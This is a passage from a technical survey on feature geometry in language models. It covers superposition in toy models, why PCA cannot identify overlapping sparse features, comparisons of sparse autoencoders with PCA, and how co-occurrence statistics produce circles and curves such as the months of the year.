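where $\Sigma_\gamma$ is the covariance of the output vectors over the vocabulary. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) notes that this is the same as whitening, which rescales the vectors so that their covariance is the identity, and then using ordinary inner products. It treats values near zero between two concepts as a sign that they are separable.

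But whitening makes near-orthogonality the default. Once the covariance is the identity matrix, the participation ratio is $d$, its maximum, and the formula above puts the typical cosine between centred output vectors at about $1/\sqrt d$. Two unrelated directions would therefore usually look separable whether or not the model treats them independently. The large values, which that study interprets as associations between concepts, are more informative. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and defines an inner product under which different dictionary entries are orthogonal. Orthogonality is an assumption there, and no inner product can satisfy it exactly when there are more entries than dimensions.

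The inner product between one feature's reading direction and another's writing direction avoids this problem. It stays the same under every change of coordinates that preserves the readings, and it equals the interference that the second feature causes in the reading of the first. Measuring it takes more work than computing cosines in an embedding table, because one first has to find both directions for each feature.

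## Sparse features in superposition, and why PCA cannot recover them

Interference grows with the number of features that are active at once, so superposition works best when each feature is rare. A hidden state then has a sparse code, meaning that only a small fraction of the features are active in it. Researchers also call activations sparse when few of a layer's neurons fire, which is a different property.

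The number of active features can differ from the number of active neurons, even in a layer with two neurons. Suppose the layer writes one feature along $(1,1)$ and another along $(1,-1)$. When only the first feature is active, both neurons fire. When both features are active with strength 1, their sum is $(2,0)$, so only one neuron fires.

### How many neurons have to fire

An MLP with a ReLU sets many neuron activations to exactly zero. Most recent models use smoother functions, which produce many small values but hardly any zeros. Their MLPs are also gated, so each neuron's activation is the product of a gate value and a second value computed from the same input. In September 2025, Szatkowski and colleagues therefore measured how many activations such models can do without. In every layer, they kept just enough of each token's largest activations by absolute value to make up a fraction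 $p$ of the sum of absolute values, and set the rest to zero. They define critical sparsity as the highest share of zeros at which a model keeps at least 99% of its average accuracy on nine tasks.

| Model | Neuron activations | Gate values | MLP input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 50% | 23% | 29% |
| Gemma3-27B | 74% | 53% | 51% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 44% | 27% | 28% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 52% | 28% | 37% |
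| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47% | 17% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 40% | 54% |

Larger models mostly tolerate more zeros, with exceptions such as Qwen2.5-14B, which reaches 72%, more than the 32B model. Post-training also affects how many zeros a model tolerates, and the instruction-tuned version of Gemma3-27B reaches 84%.

These figures are weak evidence for a sparse code. With 74% of its neurons set to zero, Gemma3-27B still uses about 5,600 of 21,504 per layer for each token, while an SAE typically uses a few dozen entries. Even a vector with no sparse structure tolerates some deletion. If its coordinates are independent Gaussian numbers, removing the smaller half of them loses only 7% of the squared length. That may explain why the MLP input, which has not passed through an activation function, tolerates 28–54% zeros. The neuron activations tolerate more zeros than the input in every row, so some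 of their sparsity is probably real. But sparsity is different from low rank. Szatkowski and colleagues found that gate values had about the same effective rank as neuron activations, although gate values tolerate far fewer zeros.

Mixture-of-experts models are also sparse by design. Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 separate MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only eight of them. The critical sparsity inside the experts was similar to that of ordinary models.

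### A toy model of superposition

None of these measurements show how many features a model stores. To study that, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network whose features they knew in advance. Its input is a list of $m$ feature strengths $z_i$. Each strength is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to $d$ numbers and tries to rebuild it:

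$$h = Wz, \qquad \hat z = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b), \qquad L = \sum_i I_i\,(z_i - \hat z_i)^2.$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $I_i$ is that feature's importance weight. Without the ReLU, the best network stores only the $d$ most important features, much as PCA keeps the top components.

With the ReLU, the number of features a network stores depends on how sparse they are. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones in orthogonal directions and did not store the other three. Networks trained at 80% sparsity stored four features as two opposite pairs, and those trained at 90% stored all five as a pentagon.

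The simplest case, two equally important features in one dimension, shows why. Let $q = 1-S$ be the probability that a feature is active. If the network stores the first feature perfectly and always outputs the average, $q/2$, for the second, the expected loss is the variance of the second feature's strength, $q/3 - q^2/4$.

It could instead store the two features in opposite directions, with $W = (1, -1)$ and no bias. The outputs are $\text{ReLU}(z_1 - z_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(z_2 - z_1)$. If only the second feature is active, at 0.8, the first output is $\text{ReLU}(-0.8) = 0$, which is correct. Errors occur only when both features are active, which has probability $q^2$. Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two strengths, whose square averages $1/6$, so the expected loss is $q^2/3$.

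The opposite pair has the lower loss when $q^2/3 < q/3 - q^2/4$, which means $q < 4/7$. If each feature is active 10% of the time, the pair's loss is 0.003, compared with 0.031 for storing one feature. Without the ReLU, the pair would have twice the loss of storing one feature, even with the best bias, because every active feature would add error to the other feature's output.

At the crossing point the best solution changes abruptly, and Elhage and colleagues saw the same sharp change in trained networks. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, they measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

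$$\frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

The sum runs over all features, including feature $i$ itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each of two features that share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions scores ½. Many features had scores clustered at such fractions, including ⅔ for features arranged in a triangle and ⅖ for those in a pentagon.

Elhage and colleagues suspect that this tidy geometry is partly specific to the toy model, and say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. The amount of superposition also depends on training. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that changing the weight decay, a pressure on the size of the weights, changes how many features a similar model represents.

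Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that superposition depends on whether features exclude one another, as the possible values of "the previous token" do, so rarity may not be the most basic condition either. They trained the toy model on two groups of 20 features, with at most one active in each group. Features overlapped with others in their own group but were orthogonal to those in the other group. Every feature was active less than 4% of the time, so rarity alone can't explain which ones overlapped.

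### Three directions in a plane

The triangle is the simplest arrangement that PCA cannot recover. Take three unit vectors at 120° to one another:

$$d_1 = (1,0),\qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Each hidden state is one of these vectors, with equal chance. They sum to zero, so the mean is zero, and the covariance is

$$\tfrac13\left(d_1d_1^\top + d_2d_2^\top + d_3d_3^\top\right) = \tfrac13\begin{pmatrix} 1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac34+\tfrac34\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12 & 0\\ 0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

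The variance is ½ in every direction, so every pair of perpendicular axes is an equally good choice of principal components. Rounding or sampling noise determines which pair the software returns. At best, one of those axes happens to lie along a feature.

A sparse code can recover the three directions. If each hidden state must be a positive multiple of a single dictionary direction, only $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ fit without error, even when the strengths vary and the data form three rays from the origin. PCA with one component, by contrast, loses half the variance.

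If the code may use two active entries for each hidden state instead of one, any two directions that aren't on the same line can combine to produce every vector in the plane, so the three features are no longer the only solution.

### What a covariance matrix leaves open

The same problem arises in any number of dimensions. Let $D$ be a matrix whose $m$ columns are the feature directions, and write a hidden state as $x = Dz$. If the strengths are uncorrelated and have variances $\Lambda$ (a diagonal matrix), the covariance of the hidden states is

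$$\Sigma = D\Lambda D^\top = \left(D\Lambda^{1/2}\right)\left(D\Lambda^{1/2}\right)^\top.$$

Now mix the columns of $D\Lambda^{1/2}$ by multiplying on the right by any orthogonal matrix $Q$. Since $QQ^\top$ is the identity,

$$\left(D\Lambda^{1/2}Q\right)\left(D\Lambda^{1/2}Q\right)^\top = D\Lambda^{1/2}\,QQ^\top\Lambda^{1/2}D^\top = \Sigma.$$

The mixed columns are a different set of features with exactly the same covariance, and there is one such set for every $Q$. (In the triangle the strengths are negatively correlated, because one active feature rules out the others. The correlation raises the variance from ⅓ to ½ in every direction, so it changes the scale of the covariance but still favours no direction.)

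The covariance does not even determine how many features there are. Suppose the features are three or more evenly spaced unit vectors in the plane, and one is active at a time with equal probability. The covariance is then half the identity matrix, however many features there are. Two orthogonal features give the same covariance if one is active at a time with equal probability and a random sign, as does a Gaussian cloud with variance 1/2 in every direction and no features. PCA is guaranteed to find the feature directions only if they are orthogonal and the feature strengths are uncorrelated with different variances, and features in superposition cannot all be orthogonal.

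A flat spectrum therefore doesn't prove superposition. A model that stores 1,000 equally variable features along 1,000 orthogonal directions has a perfectly flat spectrum and no superposition. A steep spectrum doesn't rule it out either. If we add a third dimension to the triangle and the model stores a fourth feature along it, with variance 99, the eigenvalues are 99, ½ and ½. PC1 then holds 99% of the variance, but the model still stores four features in three dimensions.

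### What can identify the features

Higher moments contain information that the covariance lacks. If we project the triangle's hidden states onto a direction at angle $\theta$ from $d_1$, the average square is ½ for every $\theta$, but the average cube is

$$\tfrac13\sum_{i=1}^{3}\cos^3(\theta-\theta_i) = \tfrac14\cos 3\theta.$$

This is largest at 0°, 120° and 240°, the directions of the three features. Which moment helps depends on how the features are arranged. Here the average fourth power is ⅜ in every direction, so a method that used only fourth moments would fail.

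Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the data are as far from Gaussian as possible. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that this can recover the features, up to order, sign and scale, if their strengths are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and their directions are linearly independent. The last condition limits the number of features to the number of dimensions. Later results show that even with more features than dimensions, the directions are still determined if the strengths are independent, none is Gaussian, and no two directions lie on one line. Gaussian strengths are restricted because independent Gaussians of equal variance have the same joint distribution after any rotation.

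For sparse codes, Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein gave conditions in 2006 that don't require statistical independence. If at most $k$ features are active at a time, every set of $2k$ directions must be linearly independent, and the data must contain enough examples of every combination of $k$ features. The triangle meets the linear independence condition when $k=1$, since any two of its directions are linearly independent. It fails when $k=2$, because a plane can't contain four linearly independent directions.

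Language models can't meet these conditions exactly. With 32,768 features and 32 active at a time, there are about $10^{109}$ combinations, and real features are neither independent nor free of noise. The theorems show that the features can be identified in principle, but not that an SAE will find them. In simulations it often does. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that when known sparse features were mixed into fewer dimensions, SAEs recovered them almost perfectly if the dictionary was large enough and the sparsity penalty was neither too weak nor too strong.

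### Comparing PCA with sparse autoencoders

If features in language models are sparse and overlapping, SAE entries should be easier to interpret than principal components. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues tested this on small Pythia models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 described the texts on which a direction was active, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the direction's activity on other texts. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activity.

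In a comparison of 150 residual-stream directions per method, SAE entries scored far higher than principal components, random directions and single coordinates in the early layers. The advantage shrank with depth. ICA did about as well by layer 4, and the SAEs were hardly better than the other methods in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that features in late layers may be harder to describe from the input because they are best explained by their effect on the output.

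They also checked which statistics of a direction's activity correlated with its interpretability score. The correlation was 0.02 for variance, 0.20 for skewness (lopsidedness) and 0.15 for kurtosis (heavy tails), though they give 0.24 for kurtosis in the text. These correlations are weak, but they fit the identifiability argument because PCA ranks directions by variance, the only one of the three statistics that was almost unrelated to interpretability.

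However, the result isn't direct evidence of superposition, because dictionaries with half as many entries as the model has dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones. The advantage over PCA seems to come from choosing directions that are rarely active, whether or not they outnumber the dimensions.

Cunningham and colleagues found further evidence for this by intervening on Pythia-410M. They gave it sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with the name of the other person mentioned. They then changed the hidden states at one layer, direction by direction, towards those for the same sentence with another name. Changing SAE dictionary entries brought the model's predictions close to those for the new sentence with fewer and smaller changes than changing principal components did. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this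 advantage. However, changing all the principal components reproduces the new hidden states exactly, whereas the SAE leaves some reconstruction error. The predictions remained further from the target when the dictionary was sparser.

Later benchmarks added supervised methods, which learn from examples labelled by whether they contain a given concept. *AxBench* (2025) tested 500 concepts in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. For detection, each method had to distinguish texts with the concept from texts without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A supervised method that uses the difference between the two groups' mean hidden states scored about 0.94, SAEs about 0.70 and PCA about 0.65. For steering, each method pushed the model towards the concept, and another model rated the answers from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9, SAEs about 0.17 and PCA about 0.11.

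PCA scored low there partly because of how the benchmark used it. The benchmark centred the hidden states of texts that all contained the concept, then took the first principal component. If the concept is equally strong in all the texts, its direction is part of the mean, so centring removes it and leaves only the differences between the texts.

The SAE scores depend on how one chooses the dictionary entry for a concept. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled entries with supervision and report steering scores close to those of LoRA fine-tuning, which had scored about 0.6 in the original benchmark. The dictionaries therefore contained more useful directions than the original benchmark suggested, but finding them required labelled data, as the difference in means does. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that high sparsity may not be crucial for steering.

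PCA did better at locating variables, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. MIB, a benchmark that Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, tests this. A method picks out part of the hidden state, and the benchmark copies that part from one input to another. If the method has found the variable, the output should change as if only that variable had changed. The tests used labelled examples to choose the principal components, SAE entries or plain coordinates. PCA beat SAEs in some of these tests, and SAE entries were no better overall than plain coordinates. A supervised search for the right subspace worked best.

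One likely reason is that a variable can occupy a whole subspace, which a few principal components may cover but an SAE splits into many entries. Huang and Hahn's test on GPT-2 Small supports this. They divided the hidden state into subspaces, changed one subspace at a time, and measured how strongly the effect of five known variables was concentrated in a few subspaces. The score ranges from 0 for an even spread to nearly 1 for a single subspace. Random subspaces scored 0.21 on average, blocks of principal components 0.38 or 0.32 depending on their order, and clusters of SAE entries 0.56. Their own method scored 0.71. It rotates the space until each hidden state has close neighbours within every subspace, which requires information that a covariance matrix lacks. All the methods had to use the subspace sizes found by this one, which probably widened its lead.

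### Do SAEs create the sparsity they report?

An SAE is trained to produce a sparse code and will produce one for any data, so the code might reflect the method more than the model. Heap and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model described 100 entries from each SAE, then tried to identify the tokens on which the entries were active from the descriptions alone.

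In the largest model, the interpretability scores for trained and random weights overlapped across the layers. Reconstruction scores were often similar too, though a single dominant direction can inflate them. In another control, every occurrence of a token got a fresh random embedding, so the input had no consistent structure, and the interpretability scores fell almost to chance.

The last control shows that SAEs don't produce interpretable entries from pure noise. The random models still contained real structure, because even with random embeddings, each token has its own fixed vector and exactly one token enters at each position. This is the same structure as in the triangle example, with about 50,000 directions instead of three. An entry for a particular token correctly describes such a model, but the structure it describes did not come from training.

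Heap and colleagues also measured whether an entry responded to one token or to many. Entries became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not in later layers of the random models. So the SAEs found something that depended on training, which the average interpretability score did not reflect. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

Other experiments did separate trained networks from random ones. Trenton Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that interpretability scores were clearly higher for a trained one-layer transformer than for a random one, and Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in their smallest models. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more of the structure of chess games from trained models than from random ones. Results from interventions are also harder to dismiss, because a network with random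 weights has no learned predictions to disrupt. When Cunningham and colleagues removed an entry active on apostrophes, the model's score for a following "s" fell the most.

The variation between training runs is a more serious problem for the claim that SAEs find the model's own features. If the features were identifiable and training found them, different random starts should produce the same dictionary. Delisle and Tan's runs shared only 44–68% of their entries. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that two SAEs with 131,072 entries, trained on the same MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared about 30% of their entries. SAEs with a penalty on coefficient size agreed more than those with a fixed number of active entries.

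Some of this disagreement between runs may be harmless. If a model has more features than the dictionary has entries, two runs could each find a different subset of the real features. Training may also stop at imperfect solutions, or there may be no single best dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and error, with no point at which the fit suddenly improved. They took this as some evidence against a single correct decomposition.

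Agreement between runs wouldn't show that PCA's directions are features either. Suppose the first feature of the triangle is active 40% of the time and the others 30% each. The variance is then 0.54 along $(1,0)$ and 0.45 along $(0,1)$, so with enough data PCA returns these two directions every time. Only the first is a feature, and PCA misses the other two features.

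## Clusters and circles: geometry that comes from correlated features

In language models, related features lie close together, and PCA of the vectors for the twelve months shows a circle with the months in calendar order. In the 2022 toy model, training instead spreads the features as far apart as possible, because they occur independently and any overlap only adds error. Features in real text are correlated. For example, a text that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas or January. Much of the geometry follows from such correlations, and for simple models one can calculate it.

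### Word vectors from co-occurrence counts

Word2Vec learns a vector for each word by predicting which words occur near it, so all it can learn from is how often pairs of words occur together. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ the probability of word $i$ alone. The pointwise mutual information of the two words is

$$\text{PMI}_{ij} = \ln\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

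The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two words is 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ if they do so three times as often. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that a common version of Word2Vec implicitly factorises the table of PMI values for all word pairs. It fits vectors so that their inner products match these values, apart from a constant shift.

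In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) turn this into predictions about shapes. They use a table $M$ that closely follows the PMI but never exceeds 2, and they build on a 2025 result that training Word2Vec comes close to finding the best low-rank approximation of $M$. If $M = \Phi\Lambda\Phi^\top$ is the eigendecomposition, the word vectors with $d$ coordinates are the rows of

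$$W = \Phi_d\,\Lambda_d^{1/2},$$

where the subscript means that only the top $d$ eigenvectors remain. PCA of the word vectors therefore recovers the main patterns in the co-occurrence table. (In Wikipedia, about half of the eigenvalues of $M$ are negative, and the vectors then depend on their absolute values. This is one reason why the theory predicts the shapes and relative sizes of the components better than their overall scale.)

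### Why the months form a circle

Suppose the entry of $M$ for two months depends only on how many months apart they are, counting round the year. January and March then have the same entry as November and January. Let $c(k)$ be the entry for a gap of $k$ months, with $c(k) = c(12-k)$. Each row of the 12 × 12 table is the row above it shifted by one place, so the table is a circulant matrix.

The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves, whatever the values of $c$. To check this, multiply the table by the wave $v_j = e^{2\pi i nj/12}$, which goes round $n$ times a year:

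$$\sum_j c(j-l)\,e^{2\pi i nj/12} = e^{2\pi i nl/12}\sum_{k=0}^{11} c(k)\,e^{2\pi i nk/12}.$$

The result is the same wave times a number, the eigenvalue $\lambda_n = \sum_k c(k)\cos(2\pi nk/12)$. The waves for $n$ and $12-n$ have equal eigenvalues, and together they give a cosine and a sine. The wave with $n=0$ is constant, so centring removes it. If $c$ falls steadily with distance, the slowest remaining wave usually has the largest eigenvalue, and the top two coordinates of month $j$ are proportional to

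$$\big(\cos(2\pi j/12),\ \sin(2\pi j/12)\big).$$

These are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle.

For example, let $c$ be 1 for a month with itself and halve with every month of distance. The eigenvalues for one to six waves a year are 1.98, 0.98, 0.61, 0.42, 0.36 and 0.33. Each of the first five occurs twice, so the total variance after centring is 9.05, and the circle, formed by the two components with one wave a year, accounts for 44% of it. The two components with two waves a year account for another 22% and bend the circle into a saddle, a shape researchers have also seen in real models. If $c$ were the same for every pair of different months, all these eigenvalues would be equal and PCA would not single out a circle.

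Karkada and colleagues found that, in Wikipedia, the entries for pairs of months depend mainly on the gap between the months and fall roughly exponentially as that gap grows. The predicted circle matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia and hidden states in Gemma 2 2B. "May" is an exception among the word vectors because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when computing the components. In Gemma, "May" moves towards its place on the circle in later layers if the prompt makes clear that it is a month.

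The months form a circle even without data on how often they occur together. Karkada and colleagues set the entries for all pairs of months in the co-occurrence table to zero, as if those pairs co-occurred exactly as often as chance, and computed vectors with 1,000 coordinates for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" occurs more often with August. Together, these seasonal words produce large eigenvalues, and changing the 144 month-pair entries hardly affects the corresponding eigenvectors. Keeping only the top eigenvectors then fills in the missing entries from the rest of the table.

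Ten seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. This comparison is better evidence for the theory than the circle itself, because the same procedure fails with words that contain no information about the seasons.

### Sequences with two ends

Years do not wrap around, so their table is not circulant. Karkada and colleagues solve the case in which the entries fall exponentially with distance in time. The components are still waves, but their frequencies are no longer whole numbers. If the correlation reaches across most of the period, the first component is about half a wave and the second about a full wave. With time $t$ running from 0 to 1, they are close to

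$$x = \cos \pi t, \qquad y = \cos 2\pi t = 2x^2 - 1.$$

Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, as principal components must be, but the first, $x$, determines the second, $y$, exactly. The second component therefore doesn't show that the vectors contain any property besides time. Higher components add faster waves, which appear as ripples in a three-dimensional plot.

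The word vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves, with kinks at the two world wars, when a year's vocabulary depends on more than its distance from other years. Hidden states in Gemma 2 2B also follow the curves. However, years that share their last digits are also similar in Gemma, because each digit is a separate token. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading components vary slowly across the map. In Gemma, the first component mostly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest, and Karkada and colleagues left it out. The theory covers only word vectors, so its success with language models is an empirical finding.

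The theory also explains why Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark could read a year or a latitude from hidden states with a linear probe. A straight line is a sum of waves, so a probe can approximate the year by combining several components. According to the theory, the squared error with $r$ components shrinks at least as fast as $1/r$ for a position in time and $1/\sqrt r$ for a position on a map. A successful probe for the year therefore doesn't show that the model has a single direction for time.

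### When interference helps

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Lucas Prieto and colleagues studied how correlations between features affect a network that has to store many features in few dimensions. They listed the 10,000 most common words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing words such as "the". Each training example records which of these words occur in 20 consecutive lines of text. The network is the one from the 2022 toy model, with $d$ dimensions. Here $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ occurs and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$, column $i$ of $W$, is the word's direction. Because the features are words, the researchers know exactly what the network should store, and the correlations are those of real text.

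The part of the rebuilt strength of word $i$ that comes before the bias and the ReLU is

$$\|w_i\|^2 z_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\,z_j.$$

If the words were independent, the sum would be noise, and the network could only keep it small and use the ReLU to remove what remains. When words are correlated, the sum can carry useful information. Suppose two words always occur together and the network has one dimension for them. It can give each word the weight $1/\sqrt2$. Each word then contributes ½ to its own reading and the other word adds ½, so both readings are correct. Half of each reading is interference, and removing it would make the network worse.

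Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. They call superposition linear when a linear decoder can recover a feature whose direction overlaps with others, and nonlinear when the decoder needs a nonlinear step such as the ReLU.

Linear superposition needs much smaller weights. If the network filters out interference, each word has to supply its own reading, so $\|w_i\|^2$ must be about 1, and the squared weights for $m$ words add up to about $m$. If the network instead projects the list onto its top $d$ principal components, $W^\top W$ is a projection matrix of rank $d$. Its eigenvalues are $d$ ones and otherwise zeros, so

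$$\sum_i \|w_i\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(W^\top W) = d.$$

With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the squared weights total 10,000 for the filtered features and 200 for the projection. Weight decay penalises squared weights, so it favours the projection. However, this comparison ignores errors. The projection loses all variance outside the top 200 components, and 10,000 filtered features would interfere badly in 200 dimensions.

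In a small experiment, Prieto and colleagues trained the network on twelve artificial features correlated like the months of the year, and its solution changed with the number of dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, it arranged the features in the circle that PCA would give. With six to ten, it stored them as opposite pairs, as in the 2022 toy model. With twelve, it gave each feature its own dimension.

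With the Wikipedia words, the network grouped words by topic at a width of 200. The groups were weaker at 800 but strengthened again when the researchers added weight decay. The researchers displayed the groups in two-dimensional maps made with UMAP, which tends to exaggerate gaps between clusters. The maps still count as evidence, because UMAP was not given the semantic categories that the clusters matched. At a width of 1,000, the months formed a circle, "Christmas" lay near December, and a linear decoder explained 98% of the variance in the month words.

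At a width of 800, Prieto and colleagues counted 4,073 words in nonlinear superposition and 522 in linear superposition, using a threshold of 50% of the variance. The 522 were the most frequent words. For many of the others, both mechanisms worked together. When "Beatles" was the only word in the list, the network reconstructed almost none of it, but on real texts it explained over half of the word's variance, because related words such as the band members' surnames helped to reconstruct it. The bias and the ReLU removed false positives in texts that had the related words without "Beatles".

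A network can therefore estimate a feature fairly accurately even when it hardly stores it. Even words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance lay in sensible clusters. A word's position among related words shows that the network has learned which words tend to occur with it, but the network may have learned nothing else about the word.

### Is PCA a form of superposition?

Prieto and colleagues suggest that PCA itself can be viewed as a form of superposition. The months make their point concrete. Suppose the twelve word strengths, measured from their averages, always follow some yearly wave, so that the data have rank 2. PCA with two components represents month $j$ by

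$$w_j = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}\big(\cos(2\pi j/12),\ \sin(2\pi j/12)\big).$$

Each vector has a squared length of 1/6, so the twelve squared lengths add up to 2, as the argument about weights requires. One sixth of December's reading comes from its own strength, and the rest comes from the other eleven months, without error. All twelve directions can be read linearly even though they overlap in two dimensions, so this fits the paper's definition of superposition.

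But in this example two numbers determine all twelve strengths, so one could equally say that the network stores two features. If a text mentioned only December, December's reading would be a sixth of the correct value. The claim that PCA can store more features than dimensions is strongest when the features are nearly redundant, while superposition in the usual sense involves features that can occur in many different combinations.

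The claim is consistent with the earlier result that PCA can't recover overlapping features, because here the researchers know the twelve features in advance and can look up where the encoder puts each one. Someone who had only the two-dimensional hidden states would find the plane, but could not use PCA to learn that twelve directions in it stood for months.

### Antonym axes and human ratings

Words with related meanings also produce overlaps that are much larger than chance. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, measured these overlaps using 28 scales such as kind–cruel and soft–hard. For each scale, they took ten pairs of antonyms, rescaled the difference between each pair's token embeddings to length one, and averaged the ten differences to get an axis. They scored 301 words on each axis by the cosine between the word's embedding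 and the axis, and compared the scores with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. In three sizes of Gemma 3, the correlations between scores and ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

Many pairs of axes have cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, whereas random directions in a few thousand dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02. In Gemma-3-12B, the cosine between two axes had a correlation of 0.76 with the correlation between people's ratings on the two scales. Whitening the embeddings, which removes much of the overlap between axes, lowered the agreement between scores and ratings by about 20%. Researchers who whiten a model's vectors to separate its concepts may therefore lose some of what the model has learned about how the concepts relate.

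Psychologists have known since the 1950s that ratings on many such scales reduce to about three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity. Kozlowski and colleagues ran PCA on the 28 scores and found that three components held 40–55% of the variance. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, three components would hold at most about 18% if the scores were independent noise, so noise doesn't explain the reduction. The first component matches evaluation and the third roughly matches activity, but the second is closer to vividness, running from "plain" to "spicy".

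The three dimensions describe these 28 scales but little of the embedding table as a whole, which contains much besides emotional tone. Uneven variance in the table could also make the scores correlate even if the axes were orthogonal. In the 2026 follow-up, *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline separated these effects using hidden states from the middle layers of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with 360 words and 32 axes. Three components held over 70% of the variance in the words' scores. When they ran PCA on the axes themselves, three components held over 45% of the variance in the 3-billion-parameter Llama and over 33% in the 70-billion one, compared with about 9% for orthogonal axes. So the axes do share a small subspace, but the PCA of word scores makes it look more dominant than it is.

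The overlaps also affect steering. Adding a unit vector $a$ to a word's vector changes its projection onto another unit vector $b$ by $a\cdot b$, the cosine between them. If the model reads these directions linearly, shifting a word's vector toward "beautiful" should also make the model rate the word as kinder, by an amount that depends on the cosine. Kozlowski and colleagues moved each word's embedding along one axis by 35% of its length, rescaled it to its original length, and asked the model questions such as whether it associated "winter" more with "kind" or "cruel". The side effects on other scales grew with the cosine and reached about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest Gemma model.

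The follow-up found the same pattern for hidden states. The researchers changed the hidden states only at the positions of the word being rated, not at the position where the answer appears, so any effect on the answer had to pass through the model's later computation. The side effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but the intended effects were also smaller, by roughly a factor of ten. Larger models may simply be harder to steer this way.

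### Curves from random data

PCA can also draw smooth curves from data with no interesting structure. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that takes $n$ independent random steps in a space with many more than $n$ dimensions. For a long walk, the $k$-th component holds a share

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

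of the variance, which is 61% for PC1 and 15% for PC2. The position along that component at step $t$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi kt/n)$. A plot of PC2 against PC1 is thus the parabola that the theory predicts for years. The real path never bends back in any such way, because each step goes in a new direction.

The curve appears because a random walk's positions at nearby times share most of their steps and are therefore similar. PCA of points with gradually declining similarity gives waves, whatever made the similarity decline. Statisticians call the resulting arch a horseshoe and have long warned against treating its second axis as a separate property. The smooth curve of GPT-2's position embeddings may also reflect only a gradual decline in similarity. Even the exponential correlations that Karkada and colleagues assume between years are the same as those of a random walk pulled towards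 the origin in proportion to its distance from it.

A clean circle that explains a large share of the variance also doesn't show that a model has learned to do anything with it. A random walk that must return to its starting point after twelve steps produces one too. Its similarity table is circulant after centring, and its eigenvalues show that the first pair of waves accounts for 63% of the variance, compared with 44% in the months example above.

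The objection is sound when someone infers a mechanism from a curve, but it doesn't count against the co-occurrence theory. That theory already explains the curve by gradually declining similarity, which is measured in the text rather than assumed. The random walk doesn't explain why the vectors for December and January are similar.

### Separating an artefact from a mechanism

A simple check on a circle is the order of its points. Twelve points can lie around a circle in 11!/2, or about 20 million, different orders if we ignore the direction and the starting point, so the months would almost never fall in the correct order by chance. The seven days of the week have only 360 possible orders, so a researcher who searches many planes for a circle could find the correct order by luck. Even the correct order shows only that neighbouring months or days are similar.

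A better comparison uses other features from the same model. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped SAE dictionary elements by cosine similarity, reconstructed the hidden states from one group at a time, and ran PCA on each reconstruction. In some groups from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week or the months of the year formed a circle. The circles usually appeared in PC2 and PC3 because PC1 reflected how strongly the whole group was active. The published plots show the planes in which the circles were clearest.

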